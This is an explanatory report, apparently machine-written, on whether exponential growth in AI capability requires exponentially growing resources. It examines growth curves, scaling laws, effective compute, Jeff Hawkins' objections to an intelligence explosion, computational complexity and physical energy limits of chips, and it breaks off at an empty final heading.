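# Does exponential growth in AI capability require exponentially growing resources?

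## What does "exponential growth in capability" mean, and what counts as a resource?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved rapidly over the past decade and a half, and the companies that build them have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power, electricity and money. Researchers disagree about how closely the two trends are linked. Some expect AI to speed up its own development until growth in capability outpaces growth in resources. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who cofounded Palm Computing and the AI company Numenta, rejected that idea in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing resources and so always meets limits. People on both sides use "exponential", "capability" and "resource" in several senses, and the answer to this report's question depends on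 which senses they mean.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period of time. The formula is K(t) = K₀ × e^(g × t), where K₀ is the starting amount, t is time and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the world's installed computing capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, g is about 0.116 per month, and capacity grows by a factor of 4 in one year and 1,024 in five.

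Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year grows exponentially, but takes about 35 years to double. A single sudden jump does not establish a growth rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that treating this gap as a monthly trend would imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every year.

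Some forecasts involve hyperbolic growth, which is steeper than exponential growth because the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If something doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, the intervals add up to 24 months, by which time the quantity would be infinite. The word "singularity" in debates about AI comes from this mathematics.

### Logarithmic returns, power laws and elasticity

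Growth over time is different from the return on an input. Suppose a hypothetical system scores 50 with one unit of some input, and there are two possible rules for how its score changes as the input increases.

| Input | Score under logarithmic returns | Score under a power law with exponent ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 158 |
| 100 | 70 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,581 |

Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount to the output, here ten points. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the output by the same factor, here about 3.16, the square root of ten.

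The middle and right-hand columns differ in elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. For a power law, elasticity is constant and equal to the exponent, so in the right-hand column 1 per cent more input always raises output by about 0.5 per cent. In the middle column, elasticity shrinks as the score rises, because 1 per cent more input adds about 0.04 points, which is 0.09 per cent of a score of 50 but only 0.05 per cent of a score of 80.

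Both rules have diminishing returns, meaning each unit of input adds less to the score than the one before. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out exponential growth. If the input doubles every six months, the power-law score still grows exponentially, doubling every twelve months, while the logarithmic score grows linearly, by about three points every six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same arithmetic to AI research: with an elasticity of one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress.

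Economists usually assume that returns follow a power law. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) start from this assumption in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* and show that exponential growth in computing power can more than offset its diminishing returns. But their data from five fields fit a logarithmic rule better, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount of performance. In computer chess, that increase was associated with a gain of about 242 points in Elo, a rating based on game results.

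AI developers fit similar curves, called scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error (its "loss") from its size, data and compute. Many scaling laws are power laws, in which error falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. This pattern doesn't by itself show whether capability grows exponentially.

### Capability needs a unit

Capability here means how well an AI system performs on a given measure. Besides loss and Elo, researchers use benchmark scores (the share of a fixed set of test questions that a system answers correctly) and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every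 four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks, which is exponential growth in capability on that measure.

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100 however much the system improves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats bounded and unbounded measures separately for this reason. It adds that the mix of easy and hard questions, which benchmark designers seldom choose deliberately, also affects the shape of the curve.

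The choice of unit can turn logarithmic returns into a power law. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Over a wide range of training compute, returns on this score are roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 15 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as e raised to the power of that index, which turns the same data into a power law with an elasticity of about 6.5. Ten times the compute then yields about three million times the "capability". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this rescaling doesn't affect their test for accelerating progress, but it does affect whether capability counts as growing exponentially.

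### What counts as a resource

Resources are whatever people use to make AI more capable: compute, chips, energy, money, data, and researchers' work and time. AI researchers track compute, the number of arithmetic operations, most closely. Training compute goes into making a model, inference compute into running it, and experimental compute into testing research ideas. Having plenty of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a company might have enough inference compute to run thousands of AI researchers but too little experimental compute to test their ideas. Data is hard to measure because its quality matters as well as its amount.

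These resources can grow at very different rates. If a laboratory spends 100 million dollars on computing every year, and hardware price performance (operations per dollar) doubles every two years, then after ten years it gets 32 times as much compute for the same budget. If operations per unit of electricity rise only eightfold over that decade, its energy use quadruples. Its research staff may not grow at all. The laboratory's compute grows exponentially on a constant budget, so whether its resources grow exponentially depends on which resource is counted.

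Most studies of information technology record spending, which badly understates the growth in what the money buys, so Thompson and colleagues count operations instead of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues write the growth rate of research spending as the sum of the growth rates of input prices and input quantities. If spending is flat and prices fall by 30 per cent a year, quantities rise by about 43 per cent a year.

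The compute term in scaling laws counts operations but ignores the resources each one uses. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calls this term "logical compute". It argues that developers can keep scaling despite diminishing returns only if improvements in hardware, algorithms and computer systems keep doubling efficiency.

The answer also depends on whose resources we count. The laboratory with the flat budget got cheap chips because chipmakers paid for research and factories. A defender of Hawkins could fairly say that the growing expense had moved up the supply chain and so didn't appear in the laboratory's accounts. Anyone making a claim about what growth "needs" has to say whether it covers one company, the AI industry, or everyone who contributed.

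### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model that took 900 units of compute last year takes 300 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two:

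effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two factors add on a logarithmic scale. If, for illustration, each factor triples every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, since ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9. After two years, effective compute has grown 81-fold, while physical compute has grown ninefold.

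Physical compute can be split again, into spending and operations per dollar. Say physical compute triples each year because spending doubles and operations per dollar rise 1.5-fold. Over four years, spending rises 16-fold and effective compute 6,561-fold. Both grow exponentially, but at such different rates that we can infer rather little about spending from the claim that "exponential growth needs exponential resources".

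*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, makes the same split. It estimates yearly growth of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and rounds the combined figure down to tenfold. By these estimates, growing investment supplies a little under two fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

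One weakness of the formula is that it treats hardware and algorithms as independent, as if algorithms would keep improving at the same pace on a fixed stock of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many algorithmic gains depend on scale, so growing compute may drive much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a toy formula. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and doubling A alone raises it to 200. In the toy formula, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Capability again starts at 100, but doubling A alone leaves it there because the hardware is too small to use the better algorithm. Doubling both raises it to 400. If capability worked this way, we could infer little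 from past algorithmic gains about what algorithms could do without more chips.

### Progress that feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain. Even if a machine did all the research, new ideas might get harder to find, or some other input might run short.

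The key number is the return to research effort, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. If effort doubles every year, r is 1 when efficiency also doubles each year and ½ when efficiency rises by only 41 per cent a year.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the chips can then more than double their research effort again, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, efficiency rises too little to double research effort again, and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially without any added hardware. Real research still includes tasks that only people can do, and Tadepalli shows that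 these can stall this feedback loop even when efficiency improves fast enough to sustain it.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. A software intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Tadepalli's definition of the software version requires only a self-sustaining acceleration.

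### Three claims

With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that often travel together.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Exponential growth in capability needs exponentially growing inputs. | Capability, on a stated measure, stops growing exponentially once compute, spending and research effort level off. | Capability keeps doubling for years while all of these stay flat. |
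| (b) Even steady, linear gains need exponentially growing inputs. | Each tenfold increase in inputs adds the same amount of capability, in many fields and on measures that people care about. | Each tenfold increase multiplies capability, or capability climbs steadily on flat inputs. |
| (c) Growth of any kind must stop at physical limits. | Physics sets a minimum of energy, matter or time for each useful computation, and algorithms can't shrink the amount of computation forever. | Some route to unlimited capability on finite resources. |

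In (a) and (b), "inputs" has to mean physical and human resources. If it meant effective compute, every algorithmic improvement would be a larger input, and no evidence could count against (a). Genewein and colleagues do state the contrast in terms of effective compute: if linear gains require exponentially more of it, progress will be slow, and if capability grows in proportion to it, capability will grow exponentially. That is a sensible question about returns, but it leaves open how much of the growth in effective compute has to come from more chips and electricity.

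Claim (b) is much stronger than (a). Suppose a score is 0 at an input of 1 and rises by ten points each time the input grows tenfold. Doubling the score from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 then takes inputs of 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million. Each doubling requires squaring the input, so exponential growth in the score would need resources to grow much faster than exponentially. If output instead follows a power law in the input, with algorithms fixed, (a) is true and (b) is false. With an exponent of ½, for example, outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 take inputs of 1, 4, 9 and 16, which is slower than exponential growth.

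History is a poor test of whether capability growth needs the inputs that either claim says it does. Compute, spending, research staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown together, so we would expect to see inputs and capability both rising whether or not the inputs had to rise that fast. Cases where one input stayed constant while the others changed would be better evidence, but they are scarce.

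Claim (c) is the easiest to accept and the least informative about the near future. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before any singularity, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. Even a very high ceiling would stop fast exponential growth within decades. A quantity that doubles every year would reach a ceiling a billion times above today's level in about 30 years, and one that doubles every six months would reach it in about 15.

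## What did Jeff Hawkins claim, and does his argument hold?

Hawkins was answering I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and such machines to design all the later ones.

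This gives a chain of ever better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and every later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the return on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gets by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

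Hawkins approached the question as someone trying to build intelligent machines. He started out in the semiconductor industry, and a 1979 *Scientific American* article by the biologist Francis Crick got him interested in the brain, according to Dementia Researcher, a website for scientists. By 2008 Numenta was developing a computer memory system modelled on the neocortex, the part of the brain he considers responsible for intelligence.

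For its June 2008 report on the singularity, IEEE Spectrum asked ten scientists and technologists for their views. Only three of them expected a singularity within 70 years, according to a May 2008 blog post about the report. Douglas Hofstadter, who builds computer models of mental processes, thought intelligence was too complex for one to happen in the next couple of centuries. Hawkins, by contrast, expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans and thought this might happen quickly, but he denied that runaway growth in the machines' intelligence would follow.

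Hawkins described the singularity as exponential growth leading to infinite, or at least extremely large, intelligence. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but "extremely large" intelligence might be well within physical limits. His argument works against infinite intelligence and against exponential growth that never ends. It is much weaker against ten or twenty years of very fast growth, which could take machines far past humans.

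### The computer that designs computers

Much of Hawkins' answer survives in lukeprog (2011), *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that pairs objections to Good's idea with short replies. Hawkins asked readers to imagine a computer that could design computers faster than itself. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a computer might speed up progress for a while.
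2. There are limits to how big and how fast any computer can be, whoever designs it.
3. So it would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than humans could ever build.
4. Intelligent machines that design intelligent machines are in the same position.
5. So their intelligence will not run away.

The third step follows from the second, but it doesn't establish when the ceiling would be reached. Suppose the ceiling is a million times above today's level, which is about 20 doublings away. If human engineers double performance every year, they get there in 20 years. Suppose instead that computers take over the design work, and the doublings take 12 months, then six, then three, then six weeks, then three weeks, after which they get no shorter. Reaching the ceiling then takes less than three years. Both paths reach the same ceiling, as Hawkins said, but the difference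 in timing would matter a great deal to anyone who had to prepare for the result.

A ceiling also gives little warning. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project that draws on Hawkins, compares technology with world population and oil production, which grew explosively and then slowed. The usual formula for such an S-curve is:

growth rate = g × (1 − K / C)

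Here g is the initial growth rate, K is the present level and C is the ceiling. At a thousandth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99.9 per cent of g, and no realistic measurement would detect the slowdown. If the quantity initially doubles every year, it takes about ten more years from that point to reach half the ceiling, where the growth rate is half of g. For most of that decade, forecasts with and without the ceiling would be nearly the same.

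Hawkins' inference from computers to intelligence is also weak. His limits apply to the size and speed of hardware. Two programs can run on the same computer at the same speed and perform very differently, so a limit on hardware doesn't by itself imply a limit on intelligence. There may well be a limit on how good programs can get, but Hawkins would need a separate argument for it.

In reply, lukeprog grants that physical limits exist but says they "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system", without giving a calculation to support this. Even if the claim is right, a high limit leaves room for growth but doesn't determine how fast it will happen or what resources it will require. Similarly, the speed of light is far above the speed of any spacecraft, but that doesn't mean spacecraft are about to get much faster. AI developers could run short of affordable electricity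 or chips long before they approach a physical limit. lukeprog also doesn't address the part of Hawkins' answer that concerns resources, despite quoting it a few lines earlier.

### How long each step takes

A commenter called antigonus raised a better objection under lukeprog's post, that intelligence might bring steeply diminishing returns. Let f(x, y) be the time a designer of intelligence x needs to build a machine of intelligence y. Smarter designers can plausibly build the same machine faster, so f(x, y) falls as x rises and y stays fixed. But an intelligence explosion needs f(x, x + 1) to fall as x rises, meaning that smarter designers take less time to build something one point smarter than themselves. According to antigonus, people often confuse these two conditions.

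In an invented example, humans take 10 years to build a machine with an IQ of 180 and would need 40 years to build one with an IQ of 190. The first machine can build the second in 20 years, twice as fast as humans could, but progress has still slowed because the previous step took only 10.

How f(x, x + 1) changes as x rises determines the shape of growth:

| Time needed to build a machine one point smarter | How intelligence grows over time |
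|---|---|
| Rises with x | More and more slowly |
| Stays the same | Linearly |
| Falls in proportion to 1/x | Exponentially |
| Falls in proportion to 1/x² | Hyperbolically |

Say the step up from 100 takes a week. If the time falls in proportion to 1/x, the step up from 200 takes half a week. Going from 100 to 200 then takes about 69 weeks, and so does going from 200 to 400, which is exponential growth. If the time falls in proportion to 1/x², the formula reaches infinity after about 100 weeks. In reality some limit would intervene first, as Hawkins said. (IQ points are only a stand-in here. As with other measures of capability, a change of units can turn linear growth into exponential growth.)

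Neither Hawkins's 2008 writing nor lukeprog's reply establishes which row we are in. The evidence antigonus could find was thin. Raising a person from average intelligence to that of the computing pioneer Alan Turing takes them from being unable to design intelligent machines to being able to design a basic computer. But a basic computer is much less intelligent than an average human, so this example is evidence about f(x, y) only for a very low y, not about how hard it is for a designer to surpass itself.

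### Matter, energy and time

Hawkins' claim about resources takes up one sentence. "Exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)", he wrote, and he added that there are always limits to this. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Whatever grows exponentially consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time.
2. The supply of all three is limited.
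3. Intelligent machines are no exception.
4. So machine intelligence can't keep growing exponentially.

The opening premise is true of bacteria. Each new bacterium needs about as much food as the last one, so a colony that doubles every hour needs twice as much food every hour. The premise is also roughly true of copies of an AI system, because running twice as many copies takes about twice the computing power. But it isn't true of better designs. If a new design does the same work with half the computation, existing chips can do twice as much of that work without any more chips.

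Output depends on efficiency as well as the amount of resources, as with effective compute, so it can keep doubling on a constant supply of resources if efficiency keeps doubling. The premise is correct only when efficiency stays constant, so it is not a general law.

Hawkins could reply that efficiency has limits too. That seems right for any fixed task, since a computer can't do useful work with no operations. His argument would then be that exponential growth must end if resources and efficiency both have limits, which is hard to dispute. But efficiency gains would delay that end. If resources and efficiency can each still grow a thousandfold, output can grow a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings instead of the 10 that resources alone would allow. Anyone who forecasts the end of growth from the supply of matter and energy alone would greatly underestimate how far growth can go.

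Another reply seems more promising to me as a defence of Hawkins, though he didn't make it in 2008 in these terms.

Researchers need salaries, chips and electricity to make AI more efficient. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, then exponential growth in capability does require exponentially growing resources, but they go into improving the machines rather than running them. Whether research works this way is an empirical question that arguments about physical limits can't settle.

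Time is an odd item on Hawkins' list, because nobody can use calendar time at an exponentially growing rate, and exponential growth takes the same time for every doubling. He may have meant working time, such as hours of research or computing, which people can increase by doing more work in parallel. If he meant that each improvement takes longer than the last, the growth would not be exponential.

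His sentence is also weaker than the claim that even steady gains need exponentially growing resources. It leaves open the possibility that doubling the resources might double the intelligence. Evidence for logarithmic returns would strengthen Hawkins' conclusion, but he didn't rely on such evidence.

He returned to the physical side of growth in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2021). He described a factory that builds new factories, mines its own materials and finds its own energy, and he expected nobody to manage this in the next hundred years. If he is right, machines will depend on human industry for their chips and power for a long time. Hardware could not grow without people, but it could still grow fast, because an industry can double its output repeatedly with people working in it.

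### Learning takes time

The rest of Hawkins' 2008 answer was about learning:

1. Intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and not only from brain size or algorithms.
2. Machines, like people, will need training in particular fields.
3. Training takes time and deliberate attention.
4. So machines can't become extremely intelligent in a short time by designing one another.

According to a Stanford University student project that quotes him, he also predicted many kinds of machine for many kinds of problem, and "no single godlike intelligent machine".

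In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins bases his case against an intelligence explosion mainly on learning, no longer on matter and energy. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He sees no obvious limit to the size of artificial brains. The human neocortex has about 150,000 columns, small circuits that he regards as its basic units, and he considers an artificial neocortex with 150 million. But he doubts that size alone would achieve much. The main visual area can be twice as big in one person as in another, and the person with the larger area sees finer detail but has no "superpower".

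Speed doesn't worry Hawkins much either. Neurons need at least five milliseconds to do anything useful, and silicon transistors can work almost a million times faster. But a machine that thinks a million times faster can't learn a million times faster if it has to wait for experiments and observations. To discover planets around other stars, astronomers had to build a new type of telescope and then collect data for years. Neuroscientists have to train rats, and a faster machine wouldn't make the rats learn faster.

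This point has a precise form, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If k is a million and half the work consists of waiting for experiments, the whole project goes only twice as fast. If waiting is a tenth of the work, the project goes ten times as fast, and if it is a hundredth, about a hundred times. Hawkins is right that the slow part limits the overall speedup. But his conclusion that nothing will happen rapidly doesn't follow, because a field that speeds up tenfold gets through a decade of research in a year.

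The slow part also varies a lot between fields, as Hawkins accepts. He thinks machines could work on some mathematical problems a million times faster than people, because mathematicians mostly think, write and share ideas. A program that learns by following links on the internet could also be very fast. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compared learning to walking through a new house room by room, though he acknowledged that people can learn some things from books.

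The ability to copy what a machine has learned weakens the argument further, as Hawkins's own example shows. He imagines a school where construction robots bound for Mars might train for years. Once one robot has learned the job, engineers can transfer its learned connections to a dozen identical robots, which then don't need the years of training that each human apprentice would. Training time therefore limits how soon the first machine acquires a skill, but hardly limits how quickly the skill spreads.

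Copying alone doesn't improve the best robot, however. Machines have to learn something new to do that, and lukeprog suggested that billions of "sub-agents" could learn all over the world at once and share the results. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, and machines can combine their experience perfectly, a thousand of them could acquire it in ten hours. This works for practice that splits into independent pieces, such as driving on different roads, but not when each trial depends on the result of the last or when a single experiment takes a year. lukeprog's example also starts with a machine that is already superintelligent and spread across the internet, so it can't explain how machines would get that far.

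Hawkins also objects to the idea of superintelligence because he thinks no machine can surpass people in every field. There are too many fields, and knowledge keeps changing. If scientists make a discovery by experiment, they will know about it before any machine does, unless machines have replaced all the scientists. But people who expect an intelligence explosion often assume that machines will replace all the scientists, at least in AI research. And the feedback loop that Good described only needs machines to be better than people at designing machines, not in every field.

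Hawkins' timetable for brain research has slipped. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post, quotes him as expecting to "finish this off in less than five years", but in 2021 he wrote that a complete theory of the brain was still far off. In more recent interviews, he has focused on the methods behind current AI. He told Jiemian News, in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, that chatbots will get better at mimicking language but still have limited understanding. The summary of Life with Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent* says he calls deep learning, the technique behind those chatbots, fancy pattern matching and predicts that more brain-like AI will eventually surpass us. If he's right, developers may need new ideas as well as more chips. But that wouldn't show that capability must grow slowly once they have those ideas, or how much computing power the ideas would save.

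AI research is the field that matters most for Good's feedback loop, and it falls somewhere between mathematics and training rats. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, so they rarely have to wait for an animal to learn or a telescope to collect light, but they do have to wait for the computers. Hawkins made the same point about his own team, whose software simulations would take days to run however fast the theorists could think. More chips would let the team run more simulations at once, and better software could make each one shorter. How much AI could speed up its own development therefore depends on how many experiments each improvement takes and how much computing power those experiments use.

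## Do physics, complexity theory and the brain set a minimum cost for intelligence?

Some writers have argued on theoretical grounds that each improvement in AI must take a lot of computation, because many problems get exponentially harder as they grow. Others point to the physical limits of chips. The main evidence against both arguments is the human brain, which does a great deal of thinking on very little energy.

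### Looking further ahead

In a board game where a player always has ten legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to examine 10⁴, or 10,000, positions. Looking six moves ahead means examining 10⁶, or 1,000,000, which takes a hundred times as much computation. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds only one move of foresight. If all thinking worked like this, even steady gains in capability would need exponentially growing resources.

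Suppose a machine that puts w units of work into improving itself gets a return of log₁₀(w). With w = 1,000, the return is 3. If the machine adds those 3 units to its work and tries again, the return is log₁₀(1,003), or about 3.001. Good's feedback loop would die out almost immediately, a scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle" but doesn't expect.

Adrian Bowyer (2017), a British engineer, argued that the danger of runaway AI depends on how the computing power a machine needs grows with its intelligence. If it grows linearly, a machine ten times smarter needs a computer ten times bigger or faster, and machines that design machines could soon surpass us. If it grows exponentially, the same improvement requires a computer about 22,000 times bigger or faster (e¹⁰), and the machines would struggle to get the resources. Bowyer guessed that the growth is exponential. In his view, exponentially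 more training data had made neural networks only a little smarter, and evolution had taken three billion years to produce us.

Bowyer's figure of 22,000 is only an illustration. If a machine of intelligence s needs eˢ units of resources, going from 1 to 10 multiplies the resources by e⁹, about 8,100, while going from 2 to 20 multiplies them by e¹⁸, about 66 million. Both machines become "ten times smarter", so the multiplier depends on where they start on a scale of intelligence that nobody has. Bowyer also accepted a more basic limitation when he agreed with a reader that, if people or computers found a better method than today's neural networks, the complexity of the present method would be irrelevant.

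The writer Ramez Naam thought there would be no runaway even if the resources needed for intelligence grew quadratically, which is far slower than exponentially. He calculated that a machine twice as intelligent as its human designers could only design a machine 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because √2 is about 70 per cent of 2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself, so its successor need not be any worse. Naam also holds the amount of computation fixed. If resources can grow, then under the same quadratic assumption intelligence rises as their square root. That power law fits Hawkins' claim but not the stronger claim about steady gains.

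### Hard in theory, manageable in practice

Gwern reconstructs the complexity argument step by step and disputes nearly every step. In this argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more than they do, and the long-term effects are small.

The first reply is that typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. Complexity theorists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Twenty cities allow about 60 quadrillion tours, yet people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. Gwern also cites a program that solved a planning problem with almost 20 million logical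 variables in 14.5 seconds. These results are consistent with hardness theorems, which concern methods that must work on every possible input.

Approximate solutions are also often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computation, and a delivery company may not need that precision.

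Better methods also help with the board game. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips moves that can't affect the decision. In the best case, it cuts the number of positions examined at depth six from a million to 1,999. Depth eight still requires 19,999, so searching two moves deeper takes about ten times as much computation instead of a hundred times. The program can search much deeper on the same computer, but depth still grows only logarithmically with computation.

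Gwern's point about constant factors is right for some problems but weak for others. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as one machine being a million times faster than another. If a problem's running time grows with the square of its size, the faster machine can handle problems a thousand times larger in the same time. But if the running time doubles with every added item, it can handle only about 20 more items.

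Finally, a small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compares the world's best human chess player, with a peak rating of about 2,882, with a 2016 program rated about 3,358. The program should win about 94 per cent of single games and, ignoring draws, about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reason to expect modest gains in capability to have large effects, but it doesn't show that those gains need fewer resources. It therefore counts against the view that AI will have little impact, but not against the view that progress needs exponentially growing resources.

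### What the 2026 proofs change

There is now a firmer limit on how far approximation can avoid computational hardness. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as follows: a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main existing approximation techniques.

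For example, suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. A fast method that guaranteed 88 per cent on every network would now also give a fast solution to the travelling salesman problem. So even a slightly better approximation may require much more computation.

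But this theorem, too, is about guarantees for every input. A program may do much better than 87.8 per cent on the networks people care about. Some other problems allow approximations as close to perfect as we like. And nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is the kind of problem the theorem covers.

Later that month, another result pointed in the opposite direction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic then released its own refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a more elementary one. Any argument that relied on the hypothesis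 to show that intelligence must require large resources would have lost that premise within a week.

In practice, little has changed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, where the best exact methods still take time that roughly doubles with every added city. Even for 3-SAT, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Theorems about growth rates as inputs grow without limit, whether encouraging or discouraging, are a poor guide to how long a computation takes at realistic sizes.

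### The energy cost of an operation

Physics offers a firmer minimum. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair it was.

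The limit applies to each erased bit, so it doesn't determine how many erasures a thought requires. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a reversible computer, whose inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs, need not erase anything. Such a computer could avoid the limit, but it would need very different circuits from today's chips, which aren't reversible.

Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient these chips could become. Transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and a single 4-bit operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 of them. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and his coauthors repeatedly drew random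 plausible values for each quantity and compared the resulting efficiency limits with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time.

| Estimate of the ceiling | Improvement over the H100 | Doublings left | Years at one doubling per 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | About 40-fold | 5.4 | 14 |
| Central estimate | 207-fold | 7.7 | 21 |
| One standard deviation higher | About 1,000-fold | 10 | 27 |

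The last column uses the recent pace of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips. Chips released since 2023 have presumably made some of these gains already. The comparison holds numerical precision fixed, but developers can save more energy by using less precise numbers. If the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, a one-time move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers improves energy efficiency by another factor of 16, or four doublings.

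The ceiling would also limit how cheap computing can get. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Even if chips became free, efficiency rose 207-fold and the electricity price stayed the same, the cost per operation would fall only about 2,200-fold, or about 11 halvings.

This partly supports Hawkins. His premise will be true of physical compute once conventional chips stop getting more efficient, and efficiency gains are already too slow to offset rapid growth in compute. If compute triples in a year while efficiency rises by 29 per cent (a doubling every 2.7 years), energy use rises about 2.3-fold, so power supply may become a constraint long before chips reach their efficiency limit. But none of these figures limits how much capability developers can get from each operation.

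### A brain on 20 watts

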